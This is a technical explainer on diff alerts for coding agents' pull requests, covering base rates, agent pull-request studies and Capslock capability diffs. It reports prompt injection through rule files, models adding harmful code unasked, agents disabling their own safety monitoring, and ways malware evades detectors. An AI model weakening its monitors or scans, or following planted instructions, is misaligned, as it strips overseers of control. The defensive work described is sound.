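# Alerts on Network Calls, Environment Variable Reads, Dependencies and Build Script Changes in AI-Written Code

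## What a diff alert checks and why these four changes matter

A diff alert is an automatic warning that a proposed change to a program adds something sensitive, such as a new connection to the internet. Software teams use these alerts to decide which changes a person should read closely. They need a filter because coding agents (AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human guidance) now produce code faster than reviewers can read it.

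A diff shows the lines and files added, removed or changed between two versions of a code base. Git, the program most projects use to keep their history, prints a plus sign before each added line and a minus sign before each removed one. A pull request is a proposed change, shown as a diff, that someone must accept before it is merged into the project. GitHub's *Branches*, a guide from the largest site for hosting code, explains how a team can protect its main version so that nothing merges until automatic checks pass and a reviewer approves. An alert can therefore notify a person or block the merge.

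The alerts watch for four signals: a network call, an environment variable read, a new dependency and a build script change.

### Why these four

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a running program. Many hold ordinary settings, such as language, but others hold passwords and access tokens. Developers put these secrets there deliberately. Stripe's *API keys*, a guide for programmers who take payments through the company, warns against putting keys in source code and recommends a secrets vault, or environment variables if no vault is available.

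Attackers already look for secrets in environment variables. In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread for the second time through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and dumped what it stole into public repositories. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that every such repository it observed held a copy of the victim's environment variables. The company counted 33,185 different secrets in those copies and the worm's other files, and 3,760 of them still worked when it tested them. About a fifth of the infected machines were GitHub runners, which automatically build and test each code change, a process called continuous integration (CI).

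Network calls matter because a thief cannot use a stolen secret until it leaves the machine. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, records that Shai-Hulud sent secrets to an address the attacker controlled and also posted them to GitHub. Developers' computers routinely connect to GitHub, so a network call can be malicious even when its destination is familiar.

Dependencies are outside code that a project downloads and uses. A manifest file lists them, and a lockfile fixes each one to a version. One new line in a manifest can bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the team has read, and the new package usually has dependencies of its own. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that installing the average npm package means trusting 79 others.

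Build scripts can run before anyone reviews the change that introduces them. A build script is any file whose commands run automatically when someone installs, builds, tests or releases the software. If npm permits it, an agent that installs a package to try it out runs the package's install script before any pull request exists. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of attacks through open-source packages, found that 56% of malicious packages began their attack on installation. Until July 2026, npm ran the install scripts of every dependency by default. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 runs only those a project has explicitly allowed. The list of allowed scripts is in the project's manifest, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), so a new approval shows up in a diff. The new default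 does not stop malicious packages that act only when the program runs, which made up 43% of the 2020 collection.

### A theft and a payment form

OSV's *MAL-2026-5723* (2026), published on 13 June 2026 in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a tiny npm package named postinstall-ping. The package's install script collected every environment variable on the machine and sent them in one request to an outside address. It also suppressed errors, so a failed attempt would show the user nothing.

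All four signals are present here, split between the project's diff and the package itself. A project that adopts the package gains a new dependency, which appears in the diff as a line in the manifest and a few more in the lockfile. The install script, the environment variable read and the network call are inside the package, where a tool finds them only if it downloads and opens the package. OSV lists only one version, 1.0.0, so there was no earlier, harmless version to compare it with.

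Suppose someone asks a coding agent to let a web shop accept card payments. Stripe's *Set up your development environment* describes the usual steps. Installing the company's client library adds a dependency line to package.json, npm's manifest. The shop's code then reads a key from an environment variable and sends requests to Stripe's servers. Nobody should object to this change, but it produces three of the four signals. It may also produce the fourth, because package.json holds the project's script commands too, and a crude rule will treat any edit to that file as a build script change.

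The payment code also sends its secret over the network, because the key authenticates each request. Unlike the theft, it reads one variable by name and contacts the payment service when a customer pays. A yes-or-no signal shows none of these differences. Guo and colleagues call this a gap between capability and intent, because the same function can start an ordinary build or give an attacker control of the machine. But they found that combinations of signals are more informative than single signals. One machine-learning detector's catch rate rose from 3.2% to 79.3% for packages that both collected data and sent it out.

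### The steps of an alert

The first step in a diff alert is choosing which versions to compare. While an agent works on its copy of the project, other people keep changing the main version, so a comparison with the latest main version would mix their edits with the agent's. GitHub's pull requests avoid this by comparing against the merge base, the most recent common ancestor of the two versions.

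Next the tool lists the changed files. It should get the list from Git rather than GitHub's web page, which may not display very large diffs or files that the repository's settings hide. The tool then sorts the files by path. A manifest or lockfile goes to the dependency check, a CI configuration file to the build script check, and source code to the checks for network calls and environment variables. Sorting mistakes can let malware through. In the study by Guo and colleagues, tools that analyse only code could not detect 21% of the malware, because the harmful part was in a file that those tools do not examine.

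Within each file, the tool picks out the added lines. GitHub's *Using incremental analysis with the CodeQL CLI*, the manual for a code scanner, gives an example with three edits to one file. Two inserted lines become the range 16 to 17, a replaced line becomes the range 27 to 27, and a deleted line produces no range. This is sensible for signals that consist of additions, but a change that only removes a security check raises no alert. A binary file counts as changed throughout. If the diff is incomplete, the manual recommends scanning everything.

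The tool must then work out whether the code already did the same thing before the change. CodeQL keeps a finding only if it touches a changed line. Semgrep, another scanner, scans the new version and then the old one, and comments only on findings that the old version lacked. The second scan needs to check only the files in which the first found something. In an example from Semgrep's documentation, the first scan covered 52 files and produced 60 findings, and the second covered 4 files. These checks keep a program that has always used the network from setting off an alert whenever someone corrects a spelling mistake in it.

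This saving reduces what the scan covers. Semgrep's glossary defines its diff-aware scan as one that considers changes within modified files only, without following data from one file to another. GitLab (2025) proposed a compromise for its own scanner, which would also examine the files that depend on the modified ones, up to a set depth.

Finally, the tool reports the change through a comment on the pull request, a message, or a failed check that blocks the merge. Tools usually include a severity rating. Socket, a company that sells alerts on dependencies, rates environment variable reads as low severity in *Environment variable access*. It rates network calls as medium in *Network access*, which cautions that an alert does not necessarily mean the code is malicious.

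### Patterns, trees and graphs

Tools differ most in how they examine the added lines. The simplest method is to search for strings such as "process.env", which JavaScript programs use to read environment variables. This is fast and works on any kind of file, but it also matches comments and harmless commands. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) searched npm install scripts for suspicious keywords, including the names of download commands and password files. The search flagged 74 packages, of which 11 were malicious.

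A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, which shows, for example, which expressions are function calls and what their arguments are. The tree omits comments, spacing and line breaks. Some tools also trace a value through the tree, for example from an environment variable to a network call. Guo and colleagues ran one tool that matches text patterns and one that traces values on 6,420 malicious packages. The text patterns matched 27,350 places and the tracing rules matched 10,059, so tracing gives a reviewer far less to read. The pattern tool found nothing in 542 of the packages, and the tracing tool found nothing in 647.

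Both methods need to recognise function names, but the same instruction can be written in many ways. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) rewrote malicious Python packages without changing their behaviour, and 87.42% of the attempts got past existing detectors.

A call graph maps which functions call which, and it can extend into the dependencies. In Stripe's sample code, for example, the line that creates a product in the shop's catalogue contains no network function, because the client library makes the connection. A general search for network functions in the added lines would miss this, but a call graph traces the path from the shop's code through the library to the network. Capslock, which compares what two versions of a program can do, uses such a graph. The graph is incomplete wherever a program chooses which function to call only while it is running.

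### How a bad change gets into an agent's work

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) distinguishes several causes of similar-looking diffs. The agent may make an honest mistake, such as importing a nonexistent package because the model invented the name.

Or someone may have planted instructions in text that the agent read, an attack called prompt injection. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) sorts the risks of coding agents by source and distinguishes instructions pasted into the request, instructions on outside pages and instructions in the repository's own files. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) demonstrates the third kind with rule files, which hold a project's standing instructions to its agents. The planted instructions make the agent import a package the attacker chose,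 rather than one whose name the agent made up at random.

An agent can add a poisoned dependency without making an error. In March 2026 an attacker published a compromised release of axios, a popular library for web requests. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes how the release pulled in a second package whose install script put a remote-control program on the machine. An agent that added axios that day would have written a reasonable line of code. Finally, the model itself may add harmful code that nobody asked for.

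An alert on a new dependency fires whatever the cause, so the tool does not have to guess at motives. The person who receives the alert does need to find the cause, because the response depends on it. A mistaken import only needs to be corrected. If planted text influenced the agent, the reviewer needs to find that text and recheck everything else the agent did after reading it. After a poisoned install, OSV advises treating the computer as fully compromised and replacing every secret on it from a different machine. If the model acted on its own, its earlier changes also need review.

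### Why most alerts are false

Three numbers describe how well an alert works. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless changes that raise an alert. Recall, *r*, is the share of harmful changes that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a harmful change. Reviewers notice precision most directly, because it determines how often opening an alert is worth the trouble. Datadog, which has a language model review every pull request, has measured error rates for a system in daily use.

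Precision depends on a fourth quantity, the share of all changes that are harmful, *p*. Out of all changes, a share *rp* is harmful and raises an alert, while a share *f*(1 − *p*) is harmless and raises one anyway. So:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 10 of 10,000 pull requests are harmful, a tool with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 9 of them and also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is 1.8%, which means about 98 of every 100 alerts are false, because harmless changes far outnumber harmful ones. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting network intruders in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that it is still unclear in the field how low a false alarm rate must be.

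The formula is also a reason to distrust precision figures from test collections. Malicious packages make up 47% of the benchmark that Guo and colleagues assembled, so the imaginary tool above would have a precision of 94% on it.

Montaruli and colleagues tested their detector on a realistic mixture, about 91,800 uploads to PyPI, the Python counterpart of npm, over 37 days. Of these, 216 were malicious, or roughly one in 425. The detector has an adjustable threshold, which sets the highest false positive rate it may reach:

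| Highest false positive rate | Malicious packages caught | False alerts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 90.74% | 2.10% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 83.33% | 18.73% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 42.59% | 53.18% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 35.65% | 68.75% |

Better recall would barely help, since catching all 216 harmful packages at the 1% setting would have raised precision only to about 22%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to roughly the share of packages that are harmful, and in this test the detector then missed more than half of the harmful packages. Existing tools have much higher false positive rates, which Guo, Liu and colleagues put at 15 to 30% for PyPI detectors in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. PyPI's maintainers, who have around 20 minutes a week for this work, introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because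 of the false alarms.

Low precision is more tolerable when there are few changes to check. Montaruli and colleagues also ran their detector, at the permissive 10% setting, on 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used. No attack hit any of those packages during the test, so all 46 alerts over the 37 days were false. That is a few minutes of work a day for one engineer.

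## Everyday pull requests from coding agents: how often harmless changes raise an alert

Nearly all pull requests are harmless, so an alert that goes off whenever someone edits a build file has a false positive rate about equal to the share of ordinary pull requests that edit one. Most researchers who measure this share in public projects have used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced the collection with 456,535 pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a later release in *AIDev*, with 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025. It covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Devin and Cursor.

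AIDev records which files each pull request changed only for a subset of 33,596 pull requests. These come from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Codex opened 21,799 of the pull requests and Claude Code only 459. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found that 22 projects supplied half of the total and a single project supplied 8,913, while the median project supplied two. An average over the subset therefore mostly describes what Codex did in a small number of projects.

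The data is also old for this field. A newer release of AIDev runs to March 2026, but GitHub does not provide file lists for very large pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found that by March 2026 the lists were missing for 66% of pull requests, so they used data from June and July 2025 instead. Today's agents take on bigger jobs and probably change more files per pull request. If so, the rates below are too low.

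### Build files and CI workflows

In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) searched the AIDev subset for edits to the configuration files of 24 CI services. He found them in 2,383 of about 33,580 pull requests, or 7.1%. Almost 97% of the edits were to workflows, the configuration files of GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions. The study has no comparison with pull requests written by humans.

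The stated purpose of a pull request is a poor guide to whether it edits CI files. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorts nearly the same set of pull requests by purpose and lists only 411 as CI work, so at least four in five of the pull requests that edited CI files must have had another label, such as new feature or bug fix.

File names can also be misleading. In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) searched by name and extension for the build files of four tools (Maven, Gradle, CMake and Make). They found 632 candidate pull requests, but a manual check excluded 245, partly because some of the files were not build scripts. In the remaining 387, a scanner for bad practice in build files found nothing wrong in 824 of 945 files, before or after the agent's edit. The researchers read 100 of those files and found mostly simple changes, such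 as a new version number. The scanner found five hard-coded credentials elsewhere. The study leaves out npm's package.json, and nobody seems to have counted how often agents edit the install scripts in that file.

Soualhi and Suleiman use the widest definition. Besides CI workflows, they count files that package a program for deployment, files that set up servers, and automation scripts. In addition to AIDev, they use a second collection, MOSAIC-3M, which includes human pull requests. In each collection, about 4.5% of merged agent pull requests changed both application code and one of these infrastructure files. Another 4.4% (AIDev) or 5.3% (MOSAIC-3M) changed infrastructure without application code, so 9 to 10% changed infrastructure in all. For human pull requests, they report only the share that changed both, which was 3.3%.

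The share of mixed changes varies a great deal by agent:

| Author | AIDev | MOSAIC-3M |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Devin | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Cursor | 8.8% | not included |
| Claude Code | unreliable (94.5% of file lists missing) | 6.1% |
| Codex | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Humans | not included | 3.3% |

Based on the AIDev figures, a team that switched from Codex to Copilot could see eight times as many of these alerts without any change in risk. But Copilot's rate differs more than threefold between the collections, so the rate depends on the projects as well as the agent. A team would do better to run a proposed rule over its own past pull requests than to use a rate from the table.

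Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison with humans in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, matching Claude Code's pull requests with human ones by the same developers in the same projects. They classified 213 merged agent pull requests and 221 merged human ones by purpose. Build work, which includes dependency updates, appeared in 10.8% of the agent's and 3.6% of the humans'. CI work was similar, at 6.1% and 7.2%, while routine chores were less common in the agent's, at 3.8% against 10.4%. The three categories add up to about 21% for both groups. The samples are small, but they give no reason to think that agents do much more of this work than people do. However, 39.9% of the agent's pull requests had more than one purpose, against 12.2% of the humans', so a reviewer who gets a build alert on an agent's change will more often have to find the build edit among unrelated work.

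All of these human baselines call for some caution. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed files describing servers and cloud services. Automation bots opened about a third of the pull requests that GitHub's records attribute to humans, and much of the agents' work was not disclosed as agent-written.

### Dependencies

The two studies of dependencies have very different results. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests in four languages and found that only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency to a manifest. The rate was 6.1% in C#, 2.8% in Python, 0.2% in Go and 0.1% in TypeScript and JavaScript, counted together. Go projects made up more than a third of the sample, and without them the average rises to 2.0%.

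Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 dependency changes in the subset's 33,596 agent pull requests. About 24,000 of these (45%) were additions, whereas Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues cover seven package ecosystems rather than four languages, and each team wrote its own rules for reading manifests, but these differences seem very unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap. Twist and Zhang's figure for TypeScript and JavaScript, 9 of 7,480 pull requests, looks especially low because 38% of the 7,480 imported outside libraries. Singla and colleagues do not report what share of pull requests changed a dependency, which is the number an alert designer needs. That share is probably above 1.3%, but nobody has established by how much.

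The same data suggests that agents change fewer dependencies than people do. The 6,618 human pull requests in the comparison set contained almost 64,000 dependency changes, an average of between nine and ten per pull request, compared with 1.6 for agents. A few very large pull requests could account for much of that difference, and Singla and colleagues warn that the two groups may have been doing different tasks.

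They also checked each added or updated version against the vulnerabilities that were public when the pull request opened. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.5% of cases and humans in 1.6%. For about 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, a fixed version was already available. An alert restricted to known vulnerabilities would therefore fire on about one in 40 of the dependencies that agents add or update. It would fire much less often than an alert on every new dependency, but it would miss malicious packages that no one has reported yet, including those an attacker registered under a name the model invented.

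### Network calls, environment variables and security code

No published study appears to have counted how often agents' pull requests add a network call or an environment variable read, so a team that wants alerts on either has no outside figure to plan with. Twist and Zhang's lists of popular libraries give a partial hint about network calls. Of 7,190 Python pull requests, 125 imported the requests library and 53 imported httpx, both of which make web requests, and 65 imported OpenAI's library, which contacts the company's servers. Together, these account for at most 3.4% of the pull requests, since some may have imported more than one. The real rate of new network calls could be well above this, because a file that already imports such a library can gain a new call without a new import, and JavaScript can make web requests with no library at all. There is even less evidence on environment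 variables. Thirteen Python pull requests added python-dotenv, which loads such variables from a file, as a new dependency.

Counts of security-related pull requests in general depend heavily on the definition. Siddiq and colleagues searched titles and descriptions in the AIDev subset for words such as "token", "password" and "vulnerability", and found 2,598 pull requests. Two researchers read them all and kept 1,293, or 3.85% of the subset, so about half of the matches were false. Every match for "CVE", the prefix of the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities, was genuine, but for broad words such as "patch" and "token", only 13% to 37% were. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found only 675 security-related pull requests among a similar total of more than 33,000.

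In the most recent comparison with human code, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They scanned the changed files before and after each commit (a saved set of changes), which is close to how a diff alert works, using Semgrep for source code and OSV-Scanner for dependencies. Agents' changes introduced more security weaknesses and more dependency vulnerabilities than humans' changes did, so a team's alert rate may change when it hands work over to agents.

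### An illustration with 500 changes a week

The figures in this example are illustrative, and the review times are guesses. Suppose a team's agents open 500 pull requests a week, all harmless, and each one that touches a build file or dependency list raises one alert.

| Share that raises an alert | Alerts a week | Time at 5 minutes each | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 35 | 2.9 hours | 8.8 hours |
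| 10% | 50 | 4.2 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 20% | 100 | 8.3 hours | 25 hours |

The rate in the first row is close to Ghaleb's rate for CI files alone. The second is close to Soualhi and Suleiman's rate for all infrastructure files, and the third is close to the combined rate for build, CI and chore work in Watanabe and colleagues' sample. At five minutes per alert, the team in the second row spends about half a working day each week on alerts. At 15 minutes per alert, the alerts in the third row take more than half of one person's working time.

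If one change in 10,000 is harmful, this team would receive a harmful change about every 20 weeks, and in the second row its reviewers would open about 1,000 harmless alerts in between. Few people would still be reading carefully by then, so the rule is worth narrowing. Separating new version numbers from new commands in build files would be a sensible start, because many of the edits that Ghammam and Almukhtar read were simple.

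Raising one alert per pull request rather than one per finding also helps. At Twist and Zhang's rates, 500 pull requests would contain about 40 new dependencies, but only six or seven of the pull requests would add any. At the rate Singla and colleagues found, 500 pull requests would contain about 360 new dependencies.

Much of this reading would be new work, because many agent pull requests get no visible review today. Soualhi and Suleiman found that 79% of agent pull requests in AIDev and 49% of those in MOSAIC-3M were merged with no comment or review from anyone but the author. This is partly because maintainers use agents on their own projects and approve the results themselves. But among contributors with no formal tie to the project, 83% of human pull requests got a review and only 64% of agent ones did. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that agent pull requests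 merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as human ones. Some developers may have read the diff without leaving a comment or review, so these figures may overstate how much code was merged unread.

In Soualhi and Suleiman's matched samples, 43% (AIDev) and 56% (MOSAIC-3M) of the agent changes that mixed application code with infrastructure merged silently, in a median of 26 to 31 minutes. If an alert is only a message, the code will often be merged before anyone opens the message, so alerts on build files, at least, need to hold up the merge.

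### What GitHub checks on its own agent's changes

According to GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent, GitHub scans the agent's code for security flaws with CodeQL, scans it for secrets, and checks new dependencies against its database of known malware and vulnerabilities before the agent finishes a pull request. If a check finds a problem, Copilot tries to fix it before asking a person for review. By default, the project's workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until someone with permission to edit the project approves.

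These checks cover the four signals unevenly:

| Signal | What GitHub's checks cover |
|---|---|
| Network call | Only calls that match a known type of flaw, such as letting a user choose the address the server contacts |
| Environment variable read | Not covered as such |
| New dependency | Packages with a known malware report or serious vulnerability |
| Build script change | A person must approve before workflows run, whether or not the change edits one |

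Secret scanning leaves a gap for environment variables because it is meant to find keys in source code so that developers will move them, often into environment variables. It also can't distinguish code for a payment form from code that commits theft.

The approval step protects the secrets that workflows can use, but the reviewer gets the same request for a spelling correction as for a rewritten release workflow. Reviewers will probably start approving these requests without checking them unless there is a separate alert for changes to workflow files. Approval also comes too late to stop an install script that runs while the agent is still working. At that stage, the main protection is a limit on the agent's internet access.

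Pull requests from other agents go through whatever checks the project has set up for itself.

### Alerts on the alert's own settings

A diff alert's rules, the list of files it ignores, and the workflow that starts the scan are usually ordinary files in the same repository, so an agent that can edit the code can usually edit them too. It may do so without hostile intent. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring". An agent told to get a failing build to pass could likewise take that as permission to weaken a scan that keeps blocking it.

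Soualhi and Suleiman use the term "circular verification failure" for a related problem, in which a change edits the CI workflow and the edited workflow may then test that same change. The tool should therefore take its settings from the project's main branch, not from the pull request. Any edit to those settings should raise an alert that the agent cannot dismiss, and the merge should wait until a named person approves it. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend access controls of this kind, tied to file paths, for infrastructure files in general.

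## Capslock: comparing what two versions of a program can do

A search of the added lines misses a network connection that new code makes through another function, as with the client library in the Stripe example. Capslock, a free tool for Go programs, avoids this problem by identifying what each part of a program can do, no matter how many function calls away the sensitive operation is. Google (2023) released the tool to help developers judge the outside code they import, and suggested running it in CI to catch unexpected new capabilities after an update.

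A capability is a privileged thing that code can do, such as using the network, reading files or starting other programs. Google starts from the principle of least privilege, under which code should have only the access it needs. Capslock's home page, *Know what your dependencies can do*, gives the example of a date formatter with network access. Such a package may be harmless, but someone should find out why it needs the network.

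### From function calls to capabilities

Capslock loads the source code of the program and its dependencies and builds a call graph, a record of which functions call which others. This is difficult because a call in Go often doesn't identify the exact function that will run. A line may call "Write" on a value that could be a file, a network connection or a block of memory, each with its own Write function. Capslock uses Variable Type Analysis to work out which types of value could reach each variable, then links the call to every function it could run.

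The relevant paths end in Go's standard library, the code that comes with the language and that most programs use to reach the operating system. Capslock has a list of labels for sensitive functions in this library. According to Google's documentation, a label applies first to a whole library package and then, where needed, to single functions. For example, the package "os" has a catch-all label, but its function that changes a file's owner has the label FILES instead. Each package in the program then gets the label of every library function that its own functions can reach through the graph.

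The documentation defines 13 labels that can appear in a report. They match the four signals only in part:

| Signal | Capslock label | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Network call | NETWORK | Also covers waiting for incoming connections |
| Environment variable read | READ_SYSTEM_STATE | Also covers looking up the current folder, the user or the process number |
| New dependency | None | The dependency's labels pass to any package that calls it |
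| Build script change | None | Capslock analyses only Go code that goes into the finished program |

A package that gains READ_SYSTEM_STATE may therefore have started reading passwords, or may only have looked up which folder it is running in.

A list of one version's capabilities reveals little about whether the code is harmful. In August 2022 an attacker copied thousands of GitHub repositories and added code that sent out the user's environment variables and ran whatever commands came back. Google's *Examples* reports that Capslock finds eight capabilities in that code and seven in its own. Six appear in both, including reading the system state and starting other programs. Only the attack code uses the network and modifies the system state. If the attacker had added the code to Capslock, a comparison of the two versions would have reported those two capabilities but not the reading of environment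 variables, because Capslock already had the capability that covers it.

### A date formatter gains network access

Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025) is a companion program that makes this comparison for two revisions of a Git repository. For each package, it lists the capabilities in the second revision that were absent from the first. If *C* is the package's set of capabilities, the result is a set difference:

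new capabilities = *C*(after) \ *C*(before)

The user names two revisions to compare, such as the main branch and the agent's branch. The merge base is a safer starting point than the latest main version, because if a colleague has since given the same package network access on main, comparing against main would show nothing new in the agent's work. The user can also compare a revision with the current files, so the check can run before a pull request exists.

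Suppose a program has a package called dates, which formats dates, and another called zones, which downloads a list of time zones. Someone asks an agent to show time zone names next to dates. The agent adds one line to the function dates.Format, which now calls zones.Lookup. The line contains no network function, so a text search finds nothing, but the call graph has a new path:

dates.Format → zones.Lookup → zones.download → http.Get

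The last function belongs to the standard library, fetches a web page and has the label NETWORK. The comparison gives this result:

| Part of the program | Before | After | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| dates | None | NETWORK | NETWORK |
| zones | NETWORK | NETWORK | Nothing |
| Whole program | NETWORK | NETWORK | Nothing |

The alert appears only because Capslock keeps a separate set of capabilities for each package. Other alerts may appear with it, because any other package that calls dates.Format also gains network access, and dates itself gains any other capability that zones.Lookup can reach. Capslock can print an example path for each capability, so a reviewer can trace each entry back to the line that caused it.

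Some of these paths never run. Google's *Caveats* explains that the analysis assumes every block of code in a function might run. For example, dates gets the NETWORK label even if zones.Lookup downloads the list only when a setting is on and dates.Format always turns that setting off.

### How often an update adds a capability

Google also runs Capslock on public Go packages and publishes the results on deps.dev, its website about open-source dependencies. In *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, McClintock and Dethridge report that less than 2% of version updates add a capability, which they explain by saying that a package's first versions usually establish what it needs to do. They also found that 9% of Go packages depend, directly or indirectly, on a package that uses Go's library for starting other programs.

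If the 2% rate held for pull requests, the imaginary team from the previous section, which handles 500 pull requests a week, would get about 10 alerts a week. Reading them would take 50 minutes to two and a half hours. If one change in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would open about 200 harmless alerts for every harmful change, compared with 1,000 for a rule that fires on 10% of changes.

But the 2% is for releases of published packages, and the rate for an application's daily pull requests could be lower or higher. A release often bundles many pull requests, so the rate for each one could be lower. It could be higher because many published packages are libraries that do one job, while an application keeps gaining features that need files, networks and outside services. Agents also create new packages inside an application, and everything a new package can do counts as an addition because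 it has no earlier version.

A team that compares whole programs would probably get very few alerts, because a large application already has most capabilities. deps.dev's *github.com/derailed/popeye* lists 11 of the 13 for one version of popeye, a tool that checks Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software together), so a change to that version could add only two. The 11 include network access and, entirely through dependencies, starting other programs. Nobody appears to have published an alert rate for application pull requests, but a team can measure its own by running capslock-git-diff over a few hundred changes it has already merged.

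### Capabilities a package already has

Once a package can use the network, further network calls raise no alert. The code could contact a new address, send more data or send a password instead of a version number without changing its set of capabilities. The payment code in the Stripe example has this weakness from the start because it needs both the network and a secret from an environment variable, so a later change that sent the same secret to a thief would add no capability.

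deps.dev counts 314 direct uses of the network in a March 2021 version of *golang.org/x/net*, Go's supplementary networking library, and 321 in a version from August 2022. Both versions have the same ten capabilities, so a comparison would report nothing. A reviewer of a networking library would usually want that, but the comparison would also report nothing if one of the additional uses were malicious.

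Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025), in *GoLeash*, measured how many attacks go unnoticed in this way. In five large Go programs, they planted code that sends system information to a remote server, changing one package at a time. An attack counted as caught only if it needed a capability that the package had lacked. They compared Capslock with their own tool, GoLeash, which records what each package does while the program runs. On the 288 packages that both tools could analyse, Capslock caught 176 attacks (61%) and GoLeash caught 284 (99%). Capslock's rate was 85% for etcd, a database, but only 42% for frp, a program that relays network traffic, presumably because many of frp's packages already had network access.

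Cesarano and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Capslock's broad labels. For example, it uses one label for both reading and writing files, while GoLeash separates them. Another 365 packages ran during the tests but were missing from Capslock's call graph, typically because the program reached them in ways that static analysis cannot follow. With those included, Capslock caught 27% of the attacks on running packages. It also caught 725 of 1,056 attacks on packages that the programs import but did not use during the tests, where GoLeash could not have caught any. The attacks were artificial and the researchers were testing their own tool against a rival, but their count of what Capslock missed follows directly from the sets of labels.

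The more capabilities a package already has, the more an attacker can do without adding one. *What's in a Package?* (Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues, 2024) compared Java packages that do similar jobs, using its own list of 15 capabilities. Among packages for dependency injection, a common way of connecting the parts of a program, dagger had none of the 15 and spring-context had 10. A malicious update to dagger would therefore almost certainly add a capability, while one to spring-context might well not. This is a reason to prefer the package with fewer capabilities when both would do the job.

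Another remedy is to compare something more specific than capabilities. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) runs the old and new versions of a Python package in a sealed environment and compares, among other things, the addresses each one tries to contact. A new address counts as a difference even if the package has always used the network. Preflight found malicious behaviour in all four real compromised packages tested and raised no alarm on 100 harmless ones, although with a sample of that size the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. It also covers only code that runs. It flagged one compromised release of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, when the test program used the library's proxy server, but not when the program used only the ordinary client.

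### Code that Capslock cannot follow

Several features of Go make the call graph unreliable. A program can use reflection to choose types and functions at run time, use unsafe pointers to bypass Go's memory rules, call C code, or start another program. Capslock cannot follow a path through most of these, so it reports each as a separate capability. It uses the label UNANALYZED for paths it could not analyze because of its own limits.

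This design is sensible because hiding something behind one of these features can itself cause an alert. When Cesarano and colleagues moved their planted code into C, Capslock's average catch rate across the five programs rose from about 34% to 56%. But the label shows only that a gap exists, and someone can hide more code in a package that already has the label without causing a new alert. Such gaps are common. *Uncovering the Hidden Dangers* (2020) examined the 500 most popular open-source Go projects and found that, of those using Go's module system, 91% had unsafe code in the project or a dependency.

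The result also depends on the operating system. Go programmers can mark a file as Windows-only or Linux-only, and Capslock analyses only the files that Go would compile for the chosen system. A run for Linux therefore misses a network call in a Windows-only file. A team that releases its program for three systems needs to run Capslock once for each.

Capslock doesn't analyze build scripts. It covers only the files that "go build" would compile, which excludes shell scripts, CI workflows and Go test files. Go packages have no install scripts like npm's, so adding a dependency is less dangerous than in JavaScript. But CI runners execute a project's tests and workflows, often with access to secrets, and an agent can edit both without changing any package's capabilities. Changes to these files need a separate alert based on file paths.

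### Granularity and noise

Granularity is the size of the unit that gets its own set of capabilities. Capslock's programming interface has three granularity settings. The package setting records each capability once per package, and the function setting records it once per function. The intermediate setting also records the packages on the path to the sensitive operation. In the date example, if a second function in dates started using zones.Lookup, the function setting would report it but the package setting would not. Neither setting would report a second network call inside a function that already made one.

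git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) is a CI check built on Capslock that makes this trade-off visible. A developer runs it once to record the project's capabilities in a file, which goes into the repository. After that, the check fails whenever the code gains a capability that the file does not list, and prints the path to it. The default unit is the package. The manual describes the function setting as more precise, but warns that it makes the file much larger and that the contents change more often.

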